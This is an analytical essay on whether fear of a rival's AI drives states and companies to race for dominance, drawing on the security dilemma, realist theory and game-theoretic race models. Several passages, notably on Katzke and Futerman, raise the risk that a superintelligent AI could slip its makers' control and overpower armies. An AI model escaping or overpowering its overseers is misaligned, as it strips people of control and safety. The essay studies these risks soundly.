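# Does Fear of Being Dominated by AI Make Groups Race to Dominate First?

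## The claim and the ideas behind it

Many of the governments and companies that build artificial intelligence say they are hurrying because a rival is building it too, and if the rival gets there first, everyone else will have to live on the rival's terms. This reasoning goes back at least to the Greek historians. Since 1950 political scientists have studied it as the security dilemma, in which the steps one group takes to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond in kind. The groups discussed here are human ones, chiefly states and the companies that train the largest AI models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) identifies two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and finds that neither is meaningfully regulated.

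The claim is that a group that fears being overpowered will, because of that fear, seek overpowering strength itself. If the claim is true, the same group with the same resources would seek less power if it felt safe. The claim doesn't cover a leader who wanted to dominate the neighbours anyway and calls them a threat in speeches, or a frightened group that only improves its defences.

### Four things a frightened group may do

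A group that fears a rival's AI can try to keep pace, so that neither can bully the other. It can build a lead to give itself a margin for error. It can seek a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Or it can try to stop the rival by refusing to sell it chips, sabotaging its data centres or, at the extreme, bombing them.

It is easy to confuse these ideas when arguing about AI races, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. A government that buys more chips because its neighbour did has shown little more than that it wants parity. Arming for that reason can be sensible. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*, the political scientist Charles Glaser asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself, and accepts that sometimes it is.

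A lead in AI is further from domination than it looks. Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the case for racing. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he wanted the United States to hold a "healthy lead" partly so that it could use some of that lead for safety work. He also wrote of decisive economic and military advantage, so his position covers more than one of the four. Even a huge lead may not bring control. In a 2025 analysis for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was much stronger than its opponents but still could not impose the government it wanted.

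Pre-emption means striking a rival because you believe it is about to strike you. Prevention means acting now because you expect the rival to be too strong later, even though it may have no present plan to hurt anyone. The classic plea for prevention comes from Thucydides' account of the outbreak of the Peloponnesian War in 432 BC, in which Corinthian envoys at Sparta scolded the Spartans for letting Athens grow to twice its size "instead of crushing it in its infancy". Most fear about AI concerns what a rival might build in future, so it points towards prevention more than pre-emption.

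Fear can also lead a group to seek allies or negotiate. In *Mearsheimer's World*, a review of one of the main theories discussed below, Glenn Snyder (2002) notes that alliances can provide safety with fewer sacrifices than expansion. So even a group that has this fear may not respond in any of the four ways.

### The security dilemma

John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He wrote with the atomic bomb in mind but thought the problem was as old as human society. It arises wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them. Each group worries that the others will attack, subjugate, dominate or annihilate it, so it gathers more power to escape theirs. This makes the others less secure and pushes them to prepare for the worst. The cycle has no natural end because no group can ever feel entirely safe.

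Herz ascribed the dilemma to "men, or groups, or their leaders", so it is not confined to states, and Donald Horowitz later wrote about a similar fear of domination among ethnic groups. The dilemma fits companies less neatly because a government could order all of them to slow down at once, which no one can do to governments. Ferguson found in June 2026 that Washington had resisted regulation by the individual states and left the matter to Congress. When the government declines to order a slowdown, the companies end up in something close to the condition Herz described.

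Most of the ideas behind the claim come from two much older writers. One is Thucydides, who judged in *Peloponnesian War* that the truest cause of the war between Athens and Sparta, though the least discussed, was the growth of Athenian power and "the fear which this inspired in Lacedaemon" (Sparta). In his account of the debate at Sparta, Athenian envoys say they built their empire mainly out of fear, and that honour and self-interest came in later. They add that once their subjects hated them, it was no longer safe to let the empire go, because every city that left would fall to Sparta. Thucydides admitted that he made his speakers say roughly what he thought the occasion required, so the speech is better evidence of how he understood fear than of what the envoys said.

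Thomas Hobbes turned the observation into an argument. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, a chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Equals who want the same thing become enemies, and each must reckon with attack. Hobbes concludes from this "diffidence", by which he meant distrust, that the most reasonable way to be safe is "anticipation". A person should master as many others as possible "till he see no other power great enough to endanger him". This is very nearly the claim about AI. Later writers sometimes drop the next step in his argument. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would happily live within modest bounds, but they cannot survive for long by only defending themselves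 against conquerors, so a few greedy people are enough to make everyone else act as if they were greedy too.

Two countries can be drawn into a race even if neither is greedy. Suppose A and B each have ten large data centres, and each is content to stay at ten if the other does. A learns that B plans five more. B wants them for its hospitals and tax offices, but the same machines could train a system for breaking into A's networks, and A can't be sure what B's ministers intend. To be safe, A builds seven more. B's ministers know that they meant no harm and assume that A knows it too, so the only explanation they can think of is that A is preparing something hostile. They order ten more and cut short the safety tests on their next model to save three months. In A's capital, the officials who had always warned about B now seem to have been right. This is a spiral, in which each side takes the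 other's defensive response as proof of hostility and responds in turn. After a few rounds, both countries are poorer and more frightened than when they began, and the systems they run have been tested less.

A could also have done nothing. Snyder complains that discussions of the dilemma often omit this option, although it is half of the dilemma. If B had really been an aggressor, A might have lost far more than seven data centres by doing nothing. The threat from Nazi Germany in the 1930s, for example, was real. The dilemma's severity also varies with circumstances. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that it depends above all on whether attack is easier than defence and whether anyone can tell the two apart.

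### Telling fear from greed

Hobbes wrote that people invade for gain, for safety and for reputation. All three motives drive AI development, and gain is especially plain in the case of companies, since a better model earns more money. The motives can look identical from the outside, because a country could build the same giant data centre out of fear or ambition.

A security seeker wants only to be safe and would prefer restraint if it could be sure of others' restraint, while an expansionist wants to dominate whether or not it feels threatened. The two should therefore act differently if the threat disappears, whether because the rival has dropped out, fallen far behind or bound itself in a way that others can check.

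| Why the group wants stronger AI | What it should do once the threat is gone |
|---|---|
| Fear | Slow down, or accept a limit that also binds the rival |
| Greed for power | Press on, perhaps faster, since less stands in the way |
| Prestige | Carry on until others recognise it as first, however harmless the rival |
| Profit | Carry on for as long as customers and investors pay |

The test is hard to apply because threats seldom vanish cleanly and groups usually have several motives at once. Snyder observes that France wanted Alsace-Lorraine back after 1871 largely for reasons that had little to do with the province's military value. A group that stops may only be waiting for a better moment, but if an analyst treats every pause as concealed ambition, no evidence could count against the theory. Snyder makes this objection to the claim that Germany was merely biding its time while it was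 quiet between 1871 and 1900.

Groups' statements about their own fear deserve little weight. Later in the same history, when Athens had sent an armed expedition to Sicily, its speaker told the locals that fear made the Athenians hold their empire, that "fear makes us now come", and that they wished to enslave nobody. An expansionist has good reason to say this, and may even believe it. A group's conduct after a threat recedes is much better evidence of its motives than a speech made while the threat is at its height.

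The distinction matters because greedy and insecure rivals call for opposite treatment. According to *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024), the usual advice is to deter a greedy state by strengthening one's military advantages and showing resolve. The same approach may make an insecure state more dangerous, because the build-up confirms its fears.

### How much power makes a group safe

Even if fear does drive groups to gather power, they might stop once they have enough. Scholars in realism, the school of international relations that starts from the absence of a world government, have long disagreed about whether groups stop there.

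Defensive realists, the best known of whom is Kenneth Waltz, think a sensible state stops well short of dominance. Its first concern is to keep its position, and if it gains too much power, other states will join forces against it, leaving it less safe. Offensive realists, led by John Mearsheimer, reply that no state can tell how much power is enough today, or whether that amount will still be enough in twenty years. They conclude that the surest protection is to become a hegemon, the only great power in the system, when the chance arises.

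Snyder restates the disagreement as one about how much security a state gains from more power, relative to the resources it takes. He treats security as the probability that nobody will violate the state's core interests over some reasonable period. Each extra unit of power raises that probability a little, and the state should keep adding power until the next unit takes more resources than it is worth. Waltz thinks these gains in security shrink, so the state stops long before hegemony. Mearsheimer thinks they can grow, because a state that is already far ahead finds each further step easier. He also denies that coalitions reliably form in time to stop an aggressor. In his view, Germany's bids to dominate Europe were calculated risks that came close to succeeding.

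Mearsheimer's historical evidence is weaker than his logic. He examines six great powers and finds that Japan, Germany, the Soviet Union and Italy grew more aggressive as they grew stronger. Snyder remarks that it would be hard to choose a more aggressive set of states, and that Austria and France are missing. The United States could have expanded into Europe and Asia by 1900 but did not. Mearsheimer attributes this to the difficulty of sending armies across oceans, while Snyder wonders whether Americans simply lacked interest. The reasoning has a problem too. Waltz accepts most of Mearsheimer's starting assumptions but reaches the opposite conclusion, which suggests to Snyder that Mearsheimer also relies on an unstated assumption that states value security so highly that they will give up almost anything for a little more. In *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, Slenzok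 similarly argues that the theory rests on an implausible notion of absolute national security.

Scholars still disagree about whether the security dilemma forces states to compete. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, concludes that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. Mearsheimer, in a 2026 article summarised by India's World, writes that states in anarchy, meaning with no authority above them, "have no choice but to compete". Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* argues instead that states in anarchy can cooperate if they judge their rivals' motives correctly. Even if states compete for security, they may not seek dominance. Rosato's finding, if it holds, would make it likely that frightened states keep pace with their rivals and perhaps that they build leads, but it would not by itself show that they try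 to rule.

Even in Mearsheimer's theory, great powers are more cautious than his slogans suggest. They expand only when they expect to gain more than they lose, and they wait when rivals block them. He considers it practically impossible for a state to dominate the whole world unless it could devastate its rivals without fear of nuclear retaliation.

### Decisive strategic advantage

AI matters to this old debate because some people think it could create that exception. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for technological and other advantages sufficient for whoever holds them to "achieve complete world domination", as Mateusz quotes him. Nuclear weapons never gave anyone such an advantage, or at least not for long.

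The main argument that AI might let one group dominate the others is based on self-improvement. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can help to build better systems, which do the research better still. Developers can also make millions of copies of such systems and run them faster than any person thinks. A lead of a few months at the start might then widen into a lead of many years in technology generally. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, think it likely that a century's worth of technological progress will happen in a decade if AI keeps growing without an agreement to slow it. The military worry is that a state so far ahead might find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through, which would make the enemy's nuclear deterrent worthless.

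If that is right, it weakens the defensive realists' best argument, which is that the prospect of other states banding together deters any state from seeking hegemony. Banding together takes time, and a rival that pulled far ahead within months might leave the others none. Whether AI could make this possible is seriously disputed, but leaders who believe a rival could gain such an advantage have a reason to act on that belief even if they are wrong.

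Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one: that AI of this kind is possible, that it would be good for the United States to have it first, that the United States could get it soon enough to justify the expense, and that trying is the best course even after China reacts. Someone can accept the first and reject the rest. Fear mainly strengthens belief in the second. A person who doesn't want America to dominate the world may still back an American project because they fear a Chinese one, and people in Beijing can reason the same way about an American one.

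As of December 2026, the strongest public AI models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so nobody in Beijing can measure the real gap from the public models. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to try if Americans keep describing the contest as a race.

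## How uncertainty about a rival leads both sides to race

The imaginary countries A and B raced, even though each would have stayed at ten data centres if the other had. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show how much doubt about a rival is enough to start such a race.

### Two games that are easy to confuse

Each government can hold back or race, and how it ranks the four possible outcomes determines which game it is playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, it does better by racing whatever the rival does, though both governments would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In a trust dilemma, it prefers restraint if the rival is restrained, and races only if it expects the rival to race. The trust dilemma is also called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Every hunter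 prefers the stag, but one who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit does better to chase a rabbit too. Jervis (1978) used the stag hunt in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to explain why states that all want peace may still arm.

The table gives each outcome a payoff, a number for how much one country values it. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Outcome for one country | Trust dilemma | Trust dilemma in which the loser is dominated | Prisoner's dilemma |
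|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| How sure of the rival's restraint it must be before holding back | 50% | 83% | No degree of certainty is enough |

The two games call for different treaties. In a trust dilemma, two countries that could inspect each other's data centres would have no reason to cheat, since each does best by matching a restrained partner. Inspection isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that sees its rival holding back does better by cheating. A treaty then needs penalties that outweigh the gains from cheating, or a long relationship in which a cheated partner can retaliate.

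Officials can also misjudge their situation by leaving out an outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. The writer compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured building. He never mentioned that neither might build. Anyone who argues that "if we don't build it, they will" leaves out the same outcome.

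### What fear of domination does to the choice

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. In the first column of the table, a country that holds back can expect 3*p*, because it gets 3 if the rival also holds back and nothing otherwise. A country that races can expect 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least one half.

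Now suppose the winner of an AI race dominates the loser, and the country values being dominated at −4. Holding back is then worth 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 7*p* − 4, while racing is still worth 1 + *p*. The threshold rises to 5/6, about 83%.

A government that is 70% sure its rival will hold back would hold back too in the first case but race in the second. It likes mutual restraint best in both cases, so when it races, it does so out of fear of being dominated, without any wish to dominate. If the rival reasons the same way, it races too.

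The threshold depends on how much a country loses by misjudging its rival. A country that trusts a rival who then races loses 5, the gap between 1 and −4. A country that races against a rival who would have held back loses 1, the gap between 3 and 2. It should therefore hold back only if its rival is at least five times as likely to hold back as to race. Even if neither country became more trusting, that figure would fall if falling behind were less terrible or if a needless race were worse for the country that starts it.

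This explains why a frightened country races, but not why it would seek overpowering strength. With most weapons, a country can stop at parity with its rival. But that would not be possible if the first to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task) gained a decisive strategic advantage. A country could then be sure of escaping domination only by becoming able to dominate, so a country that wanted only security would build the same thing as one that wanted to expand.

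Jervis thought that the harm a state would suffer from wrongly trusting a rival drives the security dilemma more than anything else. He contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and might be in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' affairs. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb also centred on how much harm a wrong judgement would do. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Russians got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain".

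In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller, analysts at the American policy research organisation RAND, advise the United States to make falling behind less harmful by preparing to withstand a rival's advanced AI, instead of trying to win the race. If such preparations raised the payoff for falling behind from −4 to 0, the confidence a country needs would drop from 83% to 50%. Jervis cautions that a state that makes itself safe by becoming much stronger than everyone else frightens its neighbours again, so the protection must be something it cannot use to threaten them.

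Fear can also make a country give way. If both sides racing is a worse outcome than submission, the game is Chicken, and a country that expects its rival to race should hold back. The physicist Arthur Compton reasoned this way about the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, saying it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that toughness on one side encourages toughness on the other when conflict does little damage and striking first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness tends to make the other side back down. So fear of domination leads to a race only among leaders who think that, if their rival races, racing is better than yielding.

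### How a small suspicion can spread

The payoff example took the rival's likely behaviour as given. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), an earlier paper by the same two economists, showed how confidence in a rival can collapse even when nearly every government is peaceful.

In their model, two countries decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A country that stays unarmed while the other arms loses *d*. A country that arms loses *c*, in money or in other goals it has to give up, but gains a small amount *μ* if the other stays unarmed. Because *d* is larger than any possible *c*, every country would arm if it were certain that the other would. Because *μ* is small, almost every country would rather that nobody armed. The exception is a committed aggressor, a country whose *c* is below *μ*, which arms whatever the other does.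 Each country knows its own *c* but not its rival's.

If *p* now stands for the probability that the rival arms, a country will arm when

*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*.

Suppose that *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.1, and a country's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. The chance that a given rival is a committed aggressor is then only 1 in 80. But a 1-in-80 chance of losing 10 is enough to make a country arm if its own cost is below about 0.22, and the chance that a rival's cost is that low is 2.8%. A country that works this out faces a 2.8% chance that its rival will arm, instead of 1.25%, so it will arm if its own cost is below about 0.38. That raises the chance that a rival will arm to 4.7%. After eight such steps the chance is 31%, after twelve it is 79%, and after fourteen it is certain that both countries arm. Because these are steps in reasoning, both countries could go through all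 of them before either had built a weapon.

Baliga and Sjöström prove exactly when this happens. *F*(*c*) is the probability that a country's cost is *c* or less. If *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost, the only equilibrium (the only pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone) is for both to arm. This holds however rare committed aggressors are, as long as they might exist. If the condition fails and *μ* is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some countries hold back.

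The condition fails when countries with low arming costs are rare enough. If the chance of a committed aggressor stays at 1 in 80 but most countries have costs near the top of the range, so that *F*(*c*) is (*c*/8)² and *μ* is about 0.89, the chain of suspicion stops with fewer than 1 country in 50 arming. Fear spreads when there are enough governments in the middle, which are peaceful but easily alarmed. Andrew Kydd's earlier model had only two kinds of state, greedy ones and security seekers, and the security seekers had no reason to arm if there were few enough greedy states.

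The chain can start only if each side is unsure of the other's true preferences. A security-seeking government therefore has a strong reason to make its preferences known, and Baliga and Sjöström find that even non-binding talk can help. In their solution, moderately tough governments openly take a hard line because they most want to know what the other side will do. The governments that speak softly are then nearly all peaceful, apart from a few aggressors pretending to be. Two governments that both speak softly can usually trust each other, though occasionally one is deceived. In a prisoner's dilemma the same talk would be useless, because each side would arm whatever it heard.

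The proof assumes that governments reason flawlessly through many steps and must choose before they can observe their rival. Real governments have spies and satellites, and few reason fourteen steps deep. The proof shows that a little suspicion can be enough to start a race, but it does not show how often that happens.

### Jervis's two conditions, applied to AI

Jervis's two conditions for a severe security dilemma are that attack is easier than defence and that nobody can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. He called a world that meets both "doubly dangerous". If attack is easier, a country gets more safety from a dollar spent on attacking forces than from one spent on protection, and in a crisis it does better to strike first than to wait. If defensive arms look different from offensive ones, a country can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, for example by building forts,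 which can hold territory but can't invade it.

Leaders' beliefs about these conditions can matter more than the conditions themselves. Before the First World War, most European governments thought that attacking gave a great advantage, so they built up their armies quickly, recruited allies in advance and felt strong pressure to move first when the crisis came. The war showed that trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. Jervis writes that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

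Nuclear weapons have discouraged attack much as strong defences do. Nobody can stop a nuclear attack, but the victim can destroy the attacker in return, mostly from submarines that the attacker can't find, so there is little to gain from striking first. Superintelligence would give attackers the advantage if it made that retaliation impossible. If AI improves more gradually, rivals have time to build defences and copy what works, and a country that waits a year does not lose everything. As in 1914, a mistaken belief that attackers have the advantage could by itself cause much of the harm.

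Defensive and offensive uses of AI look much alike. A model that can find flaws in software can help its owner fix them or break into someone else's network. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that military and civilian AI are nearly impossible to tell apart. They expect a superintelligence project to be easier to detect because it would need the very largest data centres, though they grant that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far less computing power. But a rival that detected the project still might not know whether it was meant for defence or attack.

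When governments cannot tell whether a rival's arms are meant for attack or defense, they rely on what they already believe, and they can err in either direction. In 1949 a senator suggested that only a nation planning aggression need fear the new NATO treaty. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, agreed and quoted the proverb that the guilty flee when no man pursues. On that view, a Soviet protest could only be a sign of guilt. Jervis contrasts this with the British leaders who concluded that better diplomacy could have prevented the First World War, and so treated Hitler as if he wanted security and had limited grievances, when he was in fact an expansionist.

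AI is therefore close to Jervis's worst case if superintelligence would arrive suddenly and overturn nuclear deterrence. If progress is gradual, AI fits a milder case in which rivals still misread each other but can all be reasonably safe at the same time.

### Whether a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman try to show that the assumptions behind the argument for racing undermine it. They adopt two of these assumptions without defending either. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require superintelligence to arrive in a very fast jump, because otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene, and to defeat nuclear deterrence. The other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

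Katzke and Futerman argue that a race on these assumptions is dangerous in three ways. A rival that sees its deterrent is about to fail has reason to attack the project before it is finished. An AI able to overpower the world's armies would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it, and the fast jump would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Whoever commanded the system would also have as decisive an advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners, and democracy might not survive that. They conclude that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it alone, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

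They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 if both states hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. (Their table matches their text only if the second country's payoff comes first in each pair.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. Even very imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence.

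Another example in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese domination and loss of control as equally terrible. It goes ahead because that is the smaller risk, even though it is 80% confident that China will hold back. It would need to be at least 90% confident to hold back itself.

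The gap between 11% and 90% shows how much depends on the size of the dangers and on whether they threaten a country that races while its rival holds back. War does threaten such a country, because the rival might well attack a project that was about to end its independence. It is less clear that loss of control does, since Katzke and Futerman themselves blame part of that risk on haste, and a country with no close competitor could take its time. The threat to democracy is the weakest deterrent, because it falls on the citizens, and a president or general who expects to be in command may not count it as a loss.

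### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad loss of control must seem to a state before it would choose to pause out of self-interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but anyone can check the mathematics.

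Two states each choose to pause or to race. A state that pauses takes every precaution, and its AI is safe if it wins. A state that races has a safety level *s* of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. If there is one, both states lose *C*. Each state's chance of winning depends on which state is ahead and on *σ*, a measure of how uncertain the technology is. When *σ* is 0.1 and the states are evenly matched, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

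Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/*σ*, the boost from racing. A state should pause alongside a rival that pauses if

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1,

and it should pause even against a rival that races if

*C* ≥ [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1.

The table shows what these formulas give for evenly matched states.

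| Case | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | *C* of 1.6 or more | *C* of 8.9 or more |
| Smaller prize (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More technical uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Domination as bad as victory is good (*W* = 2, *σ* = 0.1) | 4.2 | 18.7 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause, whatever they expect of each other. Between these values, they face a trust dilemma, where a moratorium benefits both states but only if each believes the other will keep it.

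Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. If *C* is 2, the leader pauses, because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to take the risk of racing. The laggard races, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. It would pause too only if *C* were about 3.6 or more. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion", and it suggests that a responsible leader's example may not be enough to stop a rival from racing.

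Roussel and colleagues cap *W* at 1, so the worst a safe loser can get is zero. The last row of the table goes beyond that cap. If being dominated is worse than zero, the same formulas imply that each state must fear catastrophe far more before it will pause. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result with a simpler RAND model of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thought in most economic and military work. The first country to build it gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and if either hurries, both lose *c*. A careful country facing a hasty one has a chance *x* of finishing first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a game of trust if it is smaller. If *A* is 10 and *x* is 0.3, restraint is possible with any *c* above 0.4 when second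 place is worth 8, but *c* must be above 1.8 when second place is worth only 1.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, seems to contradict this. In its model, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when the probability of catastrophe exceeds *V*/(*V* + *D*), where *V* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The formula does not include the harm of losing the race.

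The models differ over what happens when both sides hold back. In the post's model, nobody builds superintelligence. In the other two, somebody still builds it, only more carefully, so one side still loses. An agreement to go slowly therefore leaves the fear of domination in place, whereas a ban removes it as long as everyone complies. Even under a ban, the more a country fears losing, the more confident it must be that its rival will comply before it holds back itself. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. In the post's model, a country must then be 44% confident in its rival's compliance if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 71% confident if losing is five times as bad as winning is good.

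### Whether leaders fear losing control as much as losing

All the hopeful results depend on leaders believing that an AI no one can control would be at least as bad for them as a rival's victory, and most of these models require them to believe it would be much worse. There is little evidence that leaders believe either.

The LessWrong post cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who have put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has called it "not zero". Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, though the post's author is unsure what to make of that. The speakers address how likely a catastrophe is but don't compare it with losing the race, and the companies have kept building. Apart from Xi, the speakers also lead companies rather than governments.

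Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising. They point to a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park later that year, new government institutes for AI safety, and President Biden's order that developers share their safety tests. But a government can take such steps and still intend to win the race, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

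Greater concern could even encourage racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted at length in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a few months' delay could leave them permanently behind. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, *W* would rise along with *C*. A reader of the post suggested that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may also see his own survival as a reason both to hurry and to wait.

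If leaders on both sides discount the danger, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, which mutual understanding cannot resolve. They would need penalties for cheating, a smaller prize for the winner, or repeated interaction. Abraham and colleagues find that repetition helps when AGI seems unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, so it helps least when leaders think AGI is near.

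A race can also start if only one side discounts the danger of losing control of AI. That side races whatever its rival does, and a rival that fears domination usually does best to race too. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a government that discounts the danger counts as a committed aggressor even if it means no harm and is merely confident in its engineers. Suspecting that a rival is reckless can therefore start a race in the same way as suspecting that it is hostile. American leaders who feared losing control of AI would still have reason to race until they were convinced that China's leaders feared it too, and China's leaders would need to be convinced of the same thing about them.

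## How a prize for finishing first rewards haste

Uncertainty is usually a reason to wait. A company that doesn't know whether a new factory will be profitable can wait a year to build it, losing little and perhaps avoiding an expensive mistake. As Tan (2026) recounts in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist Helen Weeds found that enough uncertainty can lead both rivals in a research race to hold off, like marathon runners who pace one another before sprinting.

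Waiting loses this value when the winner takes everything, because a rival that finishes during the delay leaves nothing to win. A group that fears domination also expects to lose its independence if a rival finishes first. In most of the games described so far, each side could only hold back or race. A prize for finishing first also raises the questions of how much safety a group will give up for speed and how early it will deploy a system it doesn't fully understand.

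### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

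Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Fear of domination enters the model by raising *e*.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *Δ*, which is then roughly its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake as long as

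*s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*,

so the leader takes that much care and no more. With a gap of 0.3, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1. The chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%. The leader wins either way, and it gives up the extra safety only to stay out of a frightened rival's reach.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race where *μ* is 2, which means skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

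| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous in nearly every case, and here more teams do too. A team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins, and each of five equal teams wins one time in five, so each has less reason to be careful. But extra teams can make a race safer. If *μ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take big risks in that situation and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

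### When it helps to know how a rival is doing

The table also shows that the risk rises as the teams learn more. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, but without that knowledge it can only guess whether cutting them would help. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, *μ* of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 78% when each team knows only its own capability to 67% when everyone knows everything.

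Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view of information in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which no state knows how close its rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer.

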